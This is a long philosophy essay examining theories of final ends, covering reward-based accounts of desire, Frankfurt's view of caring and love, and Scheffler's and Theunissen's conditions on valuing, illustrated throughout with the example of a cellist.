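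Some philosophers draw the opposite conclusion about pleasure from the same sciences. Carruthers, in *Pleasure and Desire*, argues that to desire something is to have a representation of it that includes pleasure. When we imagine an action, the brain's valuation networks respond to the imagined outcome with some degree of pleasure or displeasure, and this response becomes part of how we represent the outcome. Carruthers allows that pleasure can be unconscious, which makes his view harder to refute with cases like the depressed cellist. If he is right, pleasure is part of what makes something an end, rather than a sign that it is one.

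### Desire as the prediction of reward

Pober agrees with Arpaly and Schroeder that desires are states of the reward system but argues that they picked the wrong state. They identify a desire with the state that makes something a reward when the agent gets it. Pober's Revised Reward Theory (accepted by *Erkenntnis*, November 2024) identifies it with the reward system's prediction that the thing will be rewarding.

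In one example, Marge is disgusted by the thought of frog legs, but she tries them to avoid upsetting her host and loves them. In another, Homer, who loved Milky Way bars as a child, buys one as an adult. His mouth waters as he unwraps it, but he finds it much too sweet. On the original theory, Marge wanted frog legs all along and Homer didn't really want the Milky Way. It seems more natural to say that Marge acquired a desire at dinner and that Homer had one until he took a bite.

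Pober admits that Arpaly and Schroeder can explain these cases. Perhaps Marge always wanted things that taste like chicken and didn't know that frog legs do, while Homer wanted a certain taste and wrongly believed that the bar still had it. The more serious argument is that desires move us to get things we don't yet have, but the brain registers a reward only when it arrives. That is too late to cause the action that obtained it, whereas a prediction comes early enough.

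A defender of the original theory could say that desires cause action indirectly. Juice is a reward for the monkey, so the monkey learns to expect reward from the lever, and that expectation makes it press. But Arpaly and Schroeder set out to find whatever in the brain does the things we associate with desire. If the expectation is what moves the monkey, their method seems to favour Pober's view.

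They had considered this option and rejected it because predictions are true or false, while desires are neither. Pober replies that a desire and a belief can have the same content but differ in what we should do with them. Suppose I both believe and want it to be sunny in Boston tomorrow. If I wake up to grey skies, I should give up the belief, but I can keep the desire, and if I had a machine that controlled the weather, I would have a reason to use it.

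The revised theory fits ends better, because people pursue ends before they achieve them. But it still needs the original idea of reward. A monkey's brain responds to the light because the light predicts the juice, and to the sight of the juice because that predicts the taste. To say which of these the monkey wants for its own sake, Pober has to appeal to what is rewarding in itself rather than as a sign of something else. This makes Homer harder to describe than he first appears, because he clearly wants the bar even though it is no longer rewarding at all.

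### Creatures without a reward system

The reward theories tie desire to a particular kind of learning, which has odd results for creatures unlike us. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a creature that can't move or feel but can represent sunny days and learn from them in the right way. On Arpaly and Schroeder's view, it could desire sunny days without being pleased by them or disposed to do anything about them. Under these theories, if Bostrom's sand-counting machine planned from a fixed utility function and never learned from reward, it would have no intrinsic desires, and so no final ends, no matter how persistently it counted.

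One reply is that the reward system is defined by what it does, so a creature could have one without dopamine or even a brain. An octopus, or a machine that learns from reward, could then have final ends, but Bostrom's machine could not. Another reply is that the theory only tells us what desires are in humans and similar animals, as Pober's account of how mental states relate to the brain allows. Other creatures may want things through a different mechanism. This reply seems more sensible, but something must then make both mechanisms count as desire, and the obvious candidate is their similar effects on action, feeling and thought.

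### Desire as a cluster

Alan Goldman thinks desire is a cluster of features. Someone who wants tea will typically go and make some, enjoy the thought of it, keep thinking about it and judge it a good idea. Together these features are enough for a clear case of desire, but no single one is necessary or sufficient. *Desire's Own Reasons* adopts this view and does not identify desires with their basis in the brain. Sinhababu (2005), in *What desire is*, also denies that a desire has to contribute to reward signals, but sets stricter conditions. A person who desires something must act on any occurrent belief about how to bring it about, and must be disposed to certain feelings, such as pleasure when the desired outcome becomes more likely.

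Arpaly and Schroeder can reply that a cluster needs an explanation. If wanting tea usually brings all these features together, we can reasonably look for a common cause and call that cause the desire. The symptoms of a disease also cluster, and once doctors discovered the germ responsible, they could diagnose patients who lacked some of the usual symptoms. But this reply depends on what science will find. If several different systems turn out to produce the features, as Katz's and Berridge's doubts suggest they might, there may be nothing more to the desire than the cluster.

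The cluster view also doesn't separate final ends from instrumental ones. A cellist who wants the orchestra job only for the salary will work for it, enjoy the thought of getting it and think about it constantly. She shows every sign of desire, so those signs alone can't establish whether she wants the job for its own sake. Goldman could add that an intrinsic desire is one that doesn't depend on another desire, but then we have to ask what she wants the job for, as we did on the simple view. Reward learning at least offers an independent way to distinguish intrinsic from instrumental desires.

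Surprisingly, Schroeder's view makes the desire for food merely instrumental, because it treats hunger as serving a standing desire for the body's chemical balance. Katz objects that a hungry child who reaches for a roll surely doesn't want it only as a means to balanced blood sugar. Schroeder's claim may describe the biological function of hunger well, but it is a poor account of what the child wants. We can accept that people are sometimes wrong about their ends without rejecting their own view of them so readily on the basis of a theory of the brain.

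### Cravings the agent disowns

An addict may crave a drug while wishing to be rid of the craving. If the reward system treats the drug as a reward, taking it is apparently one of the addict's final ends, and perhaps the dominant one. Arpaly and Schroeder compare a parent who leaves small children in a freezing car overnight to take cocaine with one who does so to watch a football match. Most of us would judge the first parent a little less harshly. This difference is hard to explain if addicts simply desire drugs more than their children's safety.

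They answer that the addict desires the drug less than the behaviour suggests. Some of the behaviour is habit. Addictive drugs also make the brain predict more reward than they will bring, which adds a force that isn't part of the desire. The reviewer of their book doubts both points, arguing that people can often stop a tic once they notice it, but noticing an addiction doesn't weaken it, and that cruelty doesn't become more excusable when it becomes habitual. The reviewer also thinks that a craving is just what a strong, unsatisfied desire feels like.

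Pober cannot give the second part of their answer, because Pober identifies the desire with the inflated prediction. Pober accepts this and says there are probably other reasons to excuse addicts. The two theories therefore differ on how much the addict wants the drug, but both imply that the addict wants it for its own sake.

The reviewer suggests that some intrinsic desires might come from judgements about what would be best, independently of how rewarding it would be. These desires could underlie self-control, and an addict's struggle would then be between desires of different kinds. A reward in the technical sense needn't benefit the agent (for a parent, it can be that the child is well), so explaining everything by reward doesn't seem to make people egoists, though the reviewer worries that it does.

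Arpaly and Schroeder can also accept that taking the drug is a final end. The addict doesn't want it merely as a means, and disowning a desire doesn't make it instrumental. On this view the cellist's tapping is a final end too, since hearing the rhythm is presumably a small reward. For Frankfurt, by contrast, it matters whether the agent wants to keep the desire, and the addict would gladly lose the desire for the drug.

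## Frankfurt's view that final ends come from caring

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt built a theory of ends on the difference between wanting something and wanting to go on wanting it. For Frankfurt, caring about something means being committed to our desire for it, which takes more than wanting the thing for its own sake. He thinks our final ends come from love, which is a kind of caring.

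### The wanton

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, such as a desire for a cigarette, from second-order desires, which are desires about our desires, such as a smoker's desire to stop wanting cigarettes. A second-order volition is a second-order desire for a particular desire to be the one that moves us to act. Peeters (2016), in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, gives the example of Sharon, who has become addicted to marijuana. She wants her desire to quit, rather than her craving, to move her to act, so she enters a rehabilitation programme.

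A wanton is a creature with no second-order volitions. Frankfurt's examples are animals and small children. Helm explains in *Freedom of the Heart* that wantons can work out how to get what they want, but they act on whichever desire is strongest and don't care which one that is. A wanton addict might be torn between the drug and a night's sleep but wouldn't mind which desire won, whereas Sharon would feel that she had lost if she gave in to her craving.

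In lectures published as *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right* (2005), Frankfurt imagines that a desire to kill his beloved son comes over him out of nowhere and horrifies him. The desire is real, and firing his pistol would satisfy it, but he denies that he has even a weak reason to fire. A fact gives us a reason to do something when it shows that doing it would help us reach a goal, and killing his son is not one of his goals. It would become a goal only if he accepted the desire as his own.

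By this standard, the drug isn't one of the unwilling addict's ends, while Arpaly and Schroeder's theory makes it a final end. Frankfurt is persuasive about the father's reasons, but the addict is a harder case. She saves up for the drug, and if we ask why she is taking the bus across town, "to buy some" is a true answer. In the ordinary sense of "end", she is pursuing one, even though she wishes she weren't. Frankfurt also thinks animals can't treat anything as an end, although he allows that an insect dodging his hand is behaving intelligently. His account better describes which ends people endorse than which ends they have.

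### Why should a second-order desire have authority?

The philosopher Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a second-order desire is still a desire. If Sharon's craving needs the approval of a second-order desire before it counts as what she really wants, that second-order desire seems to need the approval of a third-order one, and so on without end. If we stop at the second level, she looks like a wanton about her second-order desires.

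Frankfurt said that a person can end the series of higher-order desires by committing herself decisively to one of her first-order desires. Watson replied, in a passage Peeters quotes, that this is arbitrary because it just means refusing to continue to higher orders. Piper, in *The Problem of Rational Final Ends*, adds that deciding that there are no more questions to ask doesn't settle whether there are. Someone who stops because she is tired of examining herself hasn't given her last desire any authority.

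In his next answer, Frankfurt compared deciding to stop examining one's desires to deciding to stop checking a sum. Someone who has added up a column of figures twice and got the same total could check it a third time, but stopping isn't arbitrary, because she has no reason to expect a different result. Similarly, a person can stop examining her desires when she finds no conflict among them and doesn't expect to find any. Frankfurt calls this condition wholeheartedness.

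In 1992 Frankfurt explained wholeheartedness as a kind of satisfaction. Helm reports that a person is satisfied with a desire when nothing in her tends to change how things stand. This stops the regress, because an absence of restlessness isn't another attitude that needs approval. But a person may feel no restlessness because she is exhausted or has never thought about the matter. Helm says that Frankfurt tries to rule out apathy by requiring her to endorse this absence when she reflects on it. We can then ask what gives that endorsement its authority, which was the original question.

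A theory of final ends may not need to settle whether second-order desires have any special authority. Even if they have none, the cellist's desire to play differs from her urge to tap on the worktop, because she would resist losing the desire to play but wouldn't mind losing the urge to tap.

### Caring about something

Frankfurt illustrates this difference with a desire to flick away a crumb. We may be happy to act on the desire, but we don't care about the crumb. He means that we wouldn't mind losing the desire, not that it has low priority. When we care about something, we want to go on wanting it, at least until we get it. We feel that we have lapsed if we neglect the desire, and we try to revive it if it starts to fade.

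Suppose a harmless pill could remove any desire we chose. For the third case in the table, suppose also that the cellist wants the orchestra job only for the salary.

| Desire | Would the person take the pill? | Does the person want the thing for its own sake? | On Frankfurt's view |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The unwilling addict's desire for the drug | Yes, gladly | Yes | Not one of the addict's goals |
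| The cellist's desire to tap | She doesn't mind either way | Yes | Wanted, but not cared about |
| Her desire to win the audition | No, not before the spring | No | Cared about as a means |
| Her desire to play the cello | No | Yes | A final end |

The third row shows that caring about an end isn't enough to make it final, because we must care about it for its own sake. Frankfurt says that we care about many things only as means, and the cellist needs to keep wanting the job if she is going to practise for it.

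Tapping is harder to classify. She doesn't do it as a means to anything, but Frankfurt says that nothing could be a final end for us if we loved nothing, so it can't be a final end either. He seems to have no name for this kind of goal. Still, unlike the simple view and the desire view, his theory distinguishes tapping from playing by more than how much she wants each.

Helm thinks Frankfurt's conditions are neither sufficient nor necessary for caring. Someone may wholeheartedly want to want to help the victims of a distant famine and still not care about them. This is a good objection to the version in which caring is just endorsing a desire without resistance. The later version also requires commitment to the desire, and a person who lets the desire to help fade without doing anything about it lacks that commitment.

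Helm's other case is more difficult. A parent whose child has rejected him may wish he didn't care so much, and perhaps he would take the pill, but he still cares. Frankfurt could apply what he says about people so miserable that they want to die. He thinks they may still love life, because what they hate is the misery. Perhaps the parent, too, only wants the pain to end. That is probably true of many such parents, but some would rather stop loving the child, and it still seems wrong to deny that the child's happiness is one of their ends. Frankfurt concedes that often the most we can say is that part of a person loves something and part of him doesn't. So a person may have a final end that only part of him supports.

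### Love and volitional necessity

In *Some Mysteries of Love* (2000), Frankfurt describes love as a disinterested concern for the flourishing of what we love, which can be a person, a country, a tradition or an ideal. His model is parents' love for their small children. He leaves romance aside because it involves too much besides love. Love is also particular. Someone who wants to help the sick may not mind which sick people she helps, but no other child, however similar, could replace a parent's own.

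To show how love creates ends, Frankfurt uses an example discussed by the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a man sees his wife and a stranger drowning and can save only one of them. Williams said that if the man stops to ask whether it is permissible to save his wife, he has "one thought too many". Frankfurt points out that the man's love for her is what matters, not their marriage, since the couple might detest each other. If he loves her, her being in trouble is already a reason for him to help. He doesn't need a further aim that saving her would serve, so her good is one of his final ends.

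Frankfurt also describes love as concern for the *existence* and the good of its object. We can apply that to the cellist's playing, even though it doesn't have interests in the way a drowning woman does. The cellist wants her playing to continue and to go well, and she wouldn't accept another pleasant hobby as a replacement.

We can't love or stop loving just by choosing to. Frankfurt calls this a volitional necessity, meaning a limit on what we can bring ourselves to will. If a father can't help loving his daughter, he also can't help treating a benefit to her as a strong reason to act. Some choices become unthinkable for him, even though he has the strength and skill to carry them out.

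Frankfurt finds the same kind of limit in Hume's remark that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger. He agrees that this preference involves no logical mistake. But we would call anyone who had it crazy, and Frankfurt thinks we would be right, because such a person could choose something the rest of us couldn't bring ourselves to choose. He calls this ability a defect of the will.

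Addicts can't help what they want either, so necessity alone doesn't distinguish love from addiction. An addict gives in unwillingly, while a wholehearted lover doesn't want to be free of the love and couldn't bring himself to take steps to end it.

Some of these necessities are nearly universal. Frankfurt thinks we can't help caring about staying alive, avoiding crippling injury, having some contact with other people and escaping endless boredom. Williams had argued that people have a reason to go on living only if they have projects they care about. Frankfurt thinks this is true only of people who are seriously depressed. He thinks the rest of us love living and look for projects because we intend to go on living and would rather not be bored.

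### Why it is useful to have final ends

Final ends also do something for the people who have them. Frankfurt made this argument in *On the Usefulness of Final Ends* (1992), which starts from the familiar idea that a means gets its value from the end it serves. He restated it in *Some Mysteries of Love*, where it has roughly these steps:

1. An activity is useful only if it serves an end. If every end a person had served only some further end, nothing they did would be truly useful.
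2. So people can do something useful only if they have at least one final end.
3. Having something useful to do matters to us for its own sake, whatever our particular ends are.
4. So it is useful to us to have final ends, because without them we would lack something that matters to us for its own sake.

The first two steps are close to Aristotle's argument that desire would otherwise be empty and vain. The third step, which is more surprising, is that useful work is also valuable in itself, *because* it is useful. We normally think that practising scales, for example, is valuable only for what it leads to. Many people who have retired with everything they need would probably agree with Frankfurt.

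We can value both achieving a final end and having it to aim at. Suppose a cellist would be equally pleased to own a certain rare recording and to master all six of Bach's cello suites. She can buy the recording in an afternoon, but mastering the suites will give her useful things to do for years, so it is a better end for her to have.

The argument is less clear about whether the work must actually be useful. Suppose a cellist keeps practising scales for an audition, as keenly as ever, because she hasn't heard that the orchestra has cancelled it. She still feels that her work has a purpose, although it no longer serves one. Frankfurt says that we need something "genuinely useful to do", which suggests that the feeling isn't enough. But if her work stops being useful without her knowing, her days needn't feel any different, and that makes it harder to use boredom to explain what is wrong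 with having no final ends.

Moran (2007), in *Review Essay on The Reasons of Love*, doubts that anyone could live without final ends in this sense. A man may go to work only to pay the rent, and pay the rent only to have somewhere to live, but the series is hard to continue without reaching something he values in itself. Moran adds that if useful activity is always valuable for its own sake, even this man's job gives him something of that kind. Frankfurt could reply that in an endless series the job wouldn't be truly useful and so wouldn't have this value, but that doesn't answer Moran's first point. If everyone has some final ends in the weak sense, their absence can't be what makes some people's lives empty.

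Moran also argues that Frankfurt uses "final end" in two senses. Sometimes it means anything we pursue for its own sake, and sometimes a goal that organises a life and settles our doubts. Tennis can be a final end in the first sense without being one in the second, since people can play it for its own sake but half-heartedly, or gradually lose interest. The argument above supports only the claim that we need ends of the first kind. To show that we need ends of the second kind, Frankfurt would have to show why a life without them goes badly.

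### Are final ends then only means?

An example from Frankfurt suggests that an end can be final even if having it is useful. A man tells a woman that loving her is the only thing that makes his life worth living. He apparently benefits from loving her, but if she believes him, she is unlikely to conclude that he is using her.

According to Frankfurt, a man can get the benefit of loving a woman only by caring about her for her own sake. If he looked after her just to give his life a purpose, he wouldn't love her, so he wouldn't have what makes loving valuable to him. Frankfurt also says that a lover takes on the interests of the person he loves as his own, so serving them is no great sacrifice.

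This reply seems right because it separates what the man aims at from how having that aim benefits him. To tell which one moves him, suppose he could be just as happy devoted to somebody else. If he wanted only a purpose for his life, he would not object to the exchange, but if he loved her, he would refuse it. Similarly, saying that the cellist's love of playing keeps her cheerful does not imply that she plays in order to be cheerful.

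The reply doesn't explain how anyone could *acquire* a final end for the sake of the benefit, which is the question Schmidtz takes up. On Frankfurt's view, nobody can do so just by deciding to, because love isn't under our direct control. But we can put ourselves in situations that make it more likely.

### Boredom

Frankfurt thinks that a person who had no final ends but was still conscious of herself would be dreadfully bored. Being bored, he says, means not caring about what is going on. Our attention loses focus and we stop noticing differences between things. If this went far enough, we would stop having experiences altogether, which he connects with our tendency to fall asleep when bored. He concludes that our dislike of boredom is an urge to keep the mind alive, and not only a dislike of an unpleasant feeling. He sees it as a kind of instinct for self-preservation that protects the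 self rather than the body.

This describes one kind of boredom, but other bored people are restless and notice how slowly time passes. On Frankfurt's account, almost everyone also has at least one final end, because almost everyone loves living. Yet a prisoner in solitary confinement presumably wants to stay alive and is still terribly bored, so final ends protect us from boredom only if they give us something to do.

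The philosopher Cheshire Calhoun argues that people can be bored even when they have plenty to do for an end they value. According to Fok's *Boredom*, one of her examples is a graduate student who is bored with her dissertation and spends hours reading inane chat groups. If the student were bored because her work lacked meaning, we would expect her to look for something more meaningful, such as a good book. Calhoun thinks she wants to escape from everything she *ought* to be doing, and a good book would be too much like work. Fok adds the example of someone who looks forward to a holiday for weeks and is then bored by it.

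Kauppinen (2019), in *Review of Doing Valuable Time by Cheshire Calhoun*, generalizes the explanation by describing boredom as an inability to engage with our present situation, whether by wanting, attending, acting or contemplating. A person can value something and still run out of ways to engage with it. The cellist might be bored by the sarabande after playing it four hundred times, but she would be appalled if somebody offered her the pill.

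Cases like these don't refute Frankfurt's claim that people without final ends would be bored, since it doesn't imply that people with final ends never are. But the cases do show that being bored with an activity is poor evidence that we don't care about it. So his description of boredom as not caring about what is going on is too simple, unless "what is going on" means only this hour of practice and not the music.

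The temporary ends that Nguyen finds in games are a stronger challenge to the claim Frankfurt does make. Someone might go from one absorbing game to another and not care if she lost her taste for any of them. She loves none of these games, but she isn't bored. Frankfurt would say that her life lacks continuity, because caring is what holds our desires together over time. That may be true, but lacking continuity is different from being bored. Moran doubts that everyone needs much unity of this kind, and thinks some people may even value doing without it.

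People can also stop being moved by ends they still endorse. Tiberius (2018), in *Doing Valuable Time*, discusses Calhoun's example of Laura Brown, a depressed wife and mother in Michael Cunningham's novel *The Hours*. Calhoun thinks that Laura still has the values of a wife and mother and wants no other life more, but that these values no longer move her. Tiberius is more inclined to say that she doesn't fully value these things. Frankfurt's account gives a mixed answer, because Laura would like to be a person who wants this life but can't do much to revive the desire. Her case suggests that a person can have one part of caring, wanting to keep a desire, without the other, working to keep it.

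### Why we must already care about something

Frankfurt argues that a person deciding how to live must ask what she does care about before asking what she should care about. He supports this with another regress argument. A thing is important only if it makes a difference, but some differences are trivial, so it must make an important difference. To find out whether the difference is important, she would have to ask what further difference it makes. Frankfurt thinks she can stop only when she reaches something she actually cares about. If she tried to set aside everything she cares about, she would have no way to begin.

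The regress shows that judgements of importance must stop somewhere, but not that they must stop at caring. Someone who thinks that pain is bad in itself can say that relieving it is an important difference, without citing another difference that makes it so. Frankfurt rejects this because he also believes that nothing is important independently of what people care about.

Moran makes a related objection. Scientists have to start with the beliefs and standards they already have, but they can revise them later. Similarly, the cellist has to start with what she already cares about, but it doesn't follow that what she *should* care about depends on it. Frankfurt allows that she might correct herself by discovering that two of her loves conflict, that orchestral life is not what she imagined, or that she cares less about playing than she had thought. But he thinks that once she has learned all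 she can about herself and the things she loves, there is nothing else to get right.

### Watson's objection

Watson thinks it also matters whether the thing is worth caring about. Piper explains that Watson answered the regress of desires by separating reason from appetite, as Plato did. In his view, our values are the principles and ends that, when calm and honest with ourselves, we would judge to make up a good and defensible life. Since these are judgements about how to live rather than desires about desires, he thinks the regress never starts.

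Watson was writing about free action, but the same objection applies to caring. Quinn's man who turns on every radio he sees might also want to keep this urge, refuse the pill, and remind himself to look for radios when the urge begins to fade. He would still see nothing good in having the radios on. He would seem to meet Frankfurt's conditions for caring, but his desire to keep the urge would be as hard to understand as the urge itself. The cellist is different because she thinks playing is worth her time.

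Frankfurt replies that love doesn't depend on a judgement of worth. He says he loved his children before he knew much about their characters, and that they are precious to him because he loves them. He even thinks a person can love something while recognising that it is thoroughly bad. Judging something valuable isn't enough to make us love it either, since we all know of valuable things that have no place in our lives. Helm's example of Martin, a busy executive, supports this last point. Martin can see that his family deserves more of his attention, and he resolves to care more about their interests, but seeing this doesn't make him care.

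According to MIT OpenCourseWare's notes on Frankfurt, Watson later admitted that we may freely do something without judging it best, because it is fun or thrilling or we love doing it. Piper raises the separate problem that calling a life "defensible" doesn't tell us what would defend it. Someone whose favourite activity is howling at the moon could call a life of howling defensible too.

A weaker form of the objection survives both points. Someone who does something because it's fun can say what is good about it without claiming that it is best, but the man with the radios can't say what is good about what he does. Moran notes that we can give reasons for caring about our work or our families by explaining what we find in them, without proving that everyone should care about them. Frankfurt accepts that whatever we love is valuable *to us*, so he and Watson could agree that the cellist finds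 her playing worthwhile. They would still disagree about whether finding it worthwhile explains why she cares about it, or the other way round.

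## The view that a final end must be valued and must guide a life

On a more demanding view than Frankfurt's, playing is one of the cellist's final ends only if she both cares about it and believes it is worth doing. She must also let it guide her plans, keep at it, and be liable to be pleased or disappointed by how it goes. The view grew out of attempts to say what it takes to value something.

### Valuing something and believing it valuable

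Most of us value far fewer things than we believe are valuable. Kubala (2017), in *Valuing and Believing Valuable*, borrows an example from the philosopher Sigrún Svavarsdóttir, who points out that a person can judge the Icelandic sagas valuable without being emotionally invested in them or motivated to read them. So valuing the sagas must involve more than judging them valuable.

Scheffler (2012), in *The Afterlife*, calls valuing a "complex syndrome" of attitudes and dispositions. He says that it normally involves at least these four:

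- a belief that the thing is valuable
- a susceptibility to various emotions about it, depending on the circumstances
- a disposition to experience those emotions as merited
- a disposition to treat certain facts about it as reasons for action when they are relevant

Kubala illustrates the list with operagoing. Someone who values operagoing thinks it worth doing. They are ecstatic at the end of Wagner's *Götterdämmerung* and disappointed when bad weather cancels a performance, and they aren't embarrassed by either feeling. They also give the opera some priority when deciding what to do.

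Scheffler had worked out the account in an earlier essay, *Valuing* (2010). Theunissen reports that he noticed there that we can desire any number of things, or believe them valuable, but can apparently value only so many. The cellist could read through a list of every instrument in the world and agree that each is worth playing, but she doesn't have enough time or feeling to value playing them all.

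Like Goldman's cluster of features, Scheffler's four conditions don't separate ends from means. The cellist could meet all four with respect to winning the audition even if she wanted the orchestra job only for the salary. Tenen observes that philosophers have said a lot about valuing but much less about how valuing a thing for its own sake differs from valuing it for the sake of other things. Scheffler offered his conditions as an account of *noninstrumental* valuing, so the belief he requires is presumably that the thing is valuable apart from what it leads to. Otherwise, the conditions show how much something matters to a person but not whether she wants it for its own sake.

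### Four conditions on having a final end

Theunissen adapted the list in her dissertation, *The Value of Humanity*. She says that a person has a final end if and only if four things are true:

1. The person believes that the end is valuable.
2. The end guides the person's long-range deliberation.
3. The person has a stable disposition to treat the end as giving reasons when it is relevant.
4. The person is susceptible to a range of appropriate emotions about the success or failure of the pursuit.

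Her example is the appreciation of vintage motorcycles. Someone with this final end thinks vintage motorcycles are worth appreciating, plans holidays around the annual expo, reads the trade magazines, and searches for parts to restore one that has been in the family for fifty years. They are frustrated if they can't find the right handlebars, and delighted when they finally ride the motorcycle around the country.

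Theunissen adds long-range guidance to Scheffler's account. Scheffler was describing the ordinary notion of valuing, and people value things like a family photograph, a friend's sense of humour and a trusted adviser's opinion. These aren't things to pursue, and no one could organise a life around them. Theunissen also requires the disposition in the third condition to be stable, to exclude brief bursts of enthusiasm like the would-be writer's.

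Theunissen dropped the requirement that the person experience the emotions as merited because she thinks it follows from the others. She assumes that anyone who believes an end is valuable also believes, at least tacitly, that it is appropriate to have feelings about it. But the cellist could be certain that playing is worthwhile and still think it childish of her to cry after a bad rehearsal, so the requirement doesn't seem to follow. Theunissen may still be right to drop it, because it would be odd to conclude that the cellist doesn't value playing.

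Theunissen's account changed slightly as she restated it. In her dissertation, she treated having a final end as more than valuing. She published a book under the same title in 2020, and O'Connell (2021) quotes its definition of valuing in a review, *The Value of Humanity by Nandi Theunissen*. A person who values has "a stable motivation to pursue final ends" that she finds worthwhile, responds to emotionally, and lets structure her deliberations over time. In her 2023 chapter, Theunissen says that to value *is* to have a final end, and lists the same four conditions without the word "stable".

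The book defines valuing partly in terms of final ends, which is circular if valuing something is the same as having it as a final end. The definition makes better sense if "final end" means only something pursued for its own sake, and the rest of the definition describes a richer way of having such an end. The dissertation starts from the same thin idea, the capacity to pursue interests, projects, self-ideals and relationships for their own sake. An early summary of the first condition says "(non-instrumentally) valuable", while the full statement says only "valuable". The qualifier matters because without it the cellist's audition would meet all four conditions.

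None of these versions lists sustained engagement as a condition. Theunissen introduces it in defending the third condition, arguing that without stable dispositions a person's engagement with an end will be superficial, and that "a life without sustained engagement cannot be well-going". The book's phrase "motivation to pursue" comes closest to making it part of the definition. We can still examine sustained engagement alongside the other conditions, since a person can treat something as a reason without acting on it.

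### What each condition adds

The requirement that a person believe the end is worthwhile excludes Quinn's man with the radios, even if his habit takes over his life. Suppose he chooses his flat for the number of radios in the building, has turned them on every day for years, and is upset when one is broken. He could satisfy every other condition and still see nothing good in having the radios on. Theunissen thinks the belief matters because having a final end is a rational attitude, one that responds to reasons. To respond to reasons, she says, a person must believe, at least tacitly, that something about the end makes it good.

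Kubala argues that people can value things without this belief. In one example, Rafael thinks professional sport is a waste of time, but he gets caught up in the 2008 European football championship while living in Munich. He watches the matches in pubs, learns about the German players and is frustrated when Spain score in the final, and he isn't ashamed of any of this. When asked whether following football is a worthy pursuit, he still says no. Perhaps he values only the excitement of the tournament. Kubala suggests testing this by seeing whether he keeps watching football after it ends.

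If Rafael values football, a defender of the belief condition can say that he must tacitly believe it is valuable. Kubala replies that the only evidence for this belief would be Rafael's feelings and behaviour. So either he values football without the belief, or we credit him with the belief just because he meets the other conditions.

Theunissen discusses Scheffler's similar case of a Red Sox fan who doesn't think his team deserves more support than the Yankees. She points out that fans can usually say something in their team's favor, such as that a retiring player has never won a championship or that the team trained its own players. Rafael could probably say something similar about the skill or suspense of a match. He wouldn't have to call football a worthy pursuit, but he could still say more than the man with the radios can. If the belief condition requires only this much, it is plausible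 and excludes very few of the things people actually do for their own sake. Kubala's example of a trashy television show is a harder case, because the viewer wants to watch this show in particular but can't name anything valuable about it.

The requirement of long-range guidance excludes far more goals. A retired teacher, for example, might have done the newspaper crossword every morning for twenty years. She thinks it is a good way to spend half an hour, and she is annoyed when the paper is late, but she has never planned anything around it. In Theunissen's terms, this is "basic valuing", in which a person responds to one worthwhile thing and then another without connecting the responses. When someone has a final end in Theunissen's sense, longer-range aims connect these responses and give them a direction.

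Long-range guidance concerns how far ahead a person plans, while stability concerns how long the person keeps those plans. The two are easily confused, and Theunissen gives much the same argument for both. But someone can plan to keep bees for thirty years and lose interest two days later. The teacher's liking for the crossword, on the other hand, is stable but involves no plans.

Theunissen allows that being spontaneous could itself be a final end. A man with this ideal might turn down a job with fixed hours and refuse to book holidays in advance, so the ideal guides his long-range decisions. His neighbour might live the same way only because he never thinks ahead. Only the first man meets Theunissen's condition, because he is guided by an idea of how he wants to live. Philosophers disagree about how long and how widely an end must guide a person to be final, but even a modest version of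 the condition would exclude the crossword.

A requirement of sustained engagement would exclude a different kind of case. A man has wanted to learn Italian all his adult life. He thinks it is worth doing, chose his last two holidays with it in mind, counts every free evening as a reason to study, and is unhappy about his lack of progress. But something else always seems more pressing, and his grammar books are still in their wrapping. He appears to meet Theunissen's four conditions as the dissertation states them, because a person can treat something as a reason and still always act on a stronger one.

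The requirement would have to be that the cellist keeps playing when she has a fair chance to, since she wouldn't lose her final end if a broken wrist stopped her for a while. Engagement can also be deep without being sustained. Theunissen notes that, as the philosopher Joseph Raz describes engaging with values, someone can do it properly on a single occasion, such as by going to the opera once, listening with understanding, and never going again.

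The emotional condition excludes people who pursue an end carefully but don't mind how it turns out. A trustee might believe in a public library, have planned its future for decades, and work for it every week, yet feel nothing if it burned down. *Valuing ice cream sandwiches* names eight philosophers, Scheffler and Theunissen among them, whose accounts of valuing include emotions, though philosophers disagree about whether an end can be final without them. Theunissen includes them because satisfaction gives people energy for their projects, while dissatisfaction leads them to adjust their plans. But the trustee could also adjust his plans just because he saw that they were failing. So the emotional condition doesn't follow from the others, even if most people who meet the others also meet this one.

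Theunissen says that a person's emotions respond primarily to how their own pursuit goes. Someone whose final end is mathematics is more vulnerable to how her own work fares than to how mathematics fares. This account fits careers and hobbies better than love. A father whose final end is his daughter's happiness will grieve if she is miserable, and having done everything he set out to do will hardly console him.

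### The cellist's three goals

We can now apply the conditions to the cellist, supposing again that she wants the orchestra job only for the salary:

| | Hearing the tapped rhythm | Winning the audition | Playing the cello |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Valuing the end | Barely, though it pleases her | Yes, as a means | Yes |
| Long-range guidance | No | Yes, until the spring | Yes, for most of her life |
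| Sustained engagement | No | Yes, until the spring | Yes |
| Emotional responsiveness | Hardly any | Yes, perhaps more than for anything else this year | Yes |
| Pursued for its own sake | Yes | No | Yes |

The tapping fails the demanding view almost completely, as the view's defenders would want. The audition nearly passes, because it has organised the cellist's days for months and she may cry for a week if she loses. Only the last row clearly shows that the audition isn't a final end, so the other rows can only add to the idea of pursuing something for its own sake, not replace it.

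The cellist's later wish for her section's bows to move together is a less clear case. She values it, works at it for thirty years and is upset when rehearsals go badly, but it guides her long-range planning only within her job. Theunissen's second condition doesn't specify how much of a person's life an end must guide, so it doesn't settle whether the wish is a final end.

### Why Theunissen needs so much

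Theunissen wants an account of final ends in order to explain why human beings matter. Kant's answer was that they have absolute value, which doesn't depend on their relation to anything else. She thinks that things are valuable only because they are or can be good *for* someone or something, and that people are no exception. In a short summary of the book, Theunissen traces the importance of people to the special way in which each of us is important to ourselves. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

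1. A thing has value only if it is, or can be, good for someone or something.
2. A good life is good for the person who lives it.
3. What a person contributes to making her own life good is to have final ends and pursue them.
4. So the capacity to have final ends makes a person able to be good for herself, and this is what makes her valuable.

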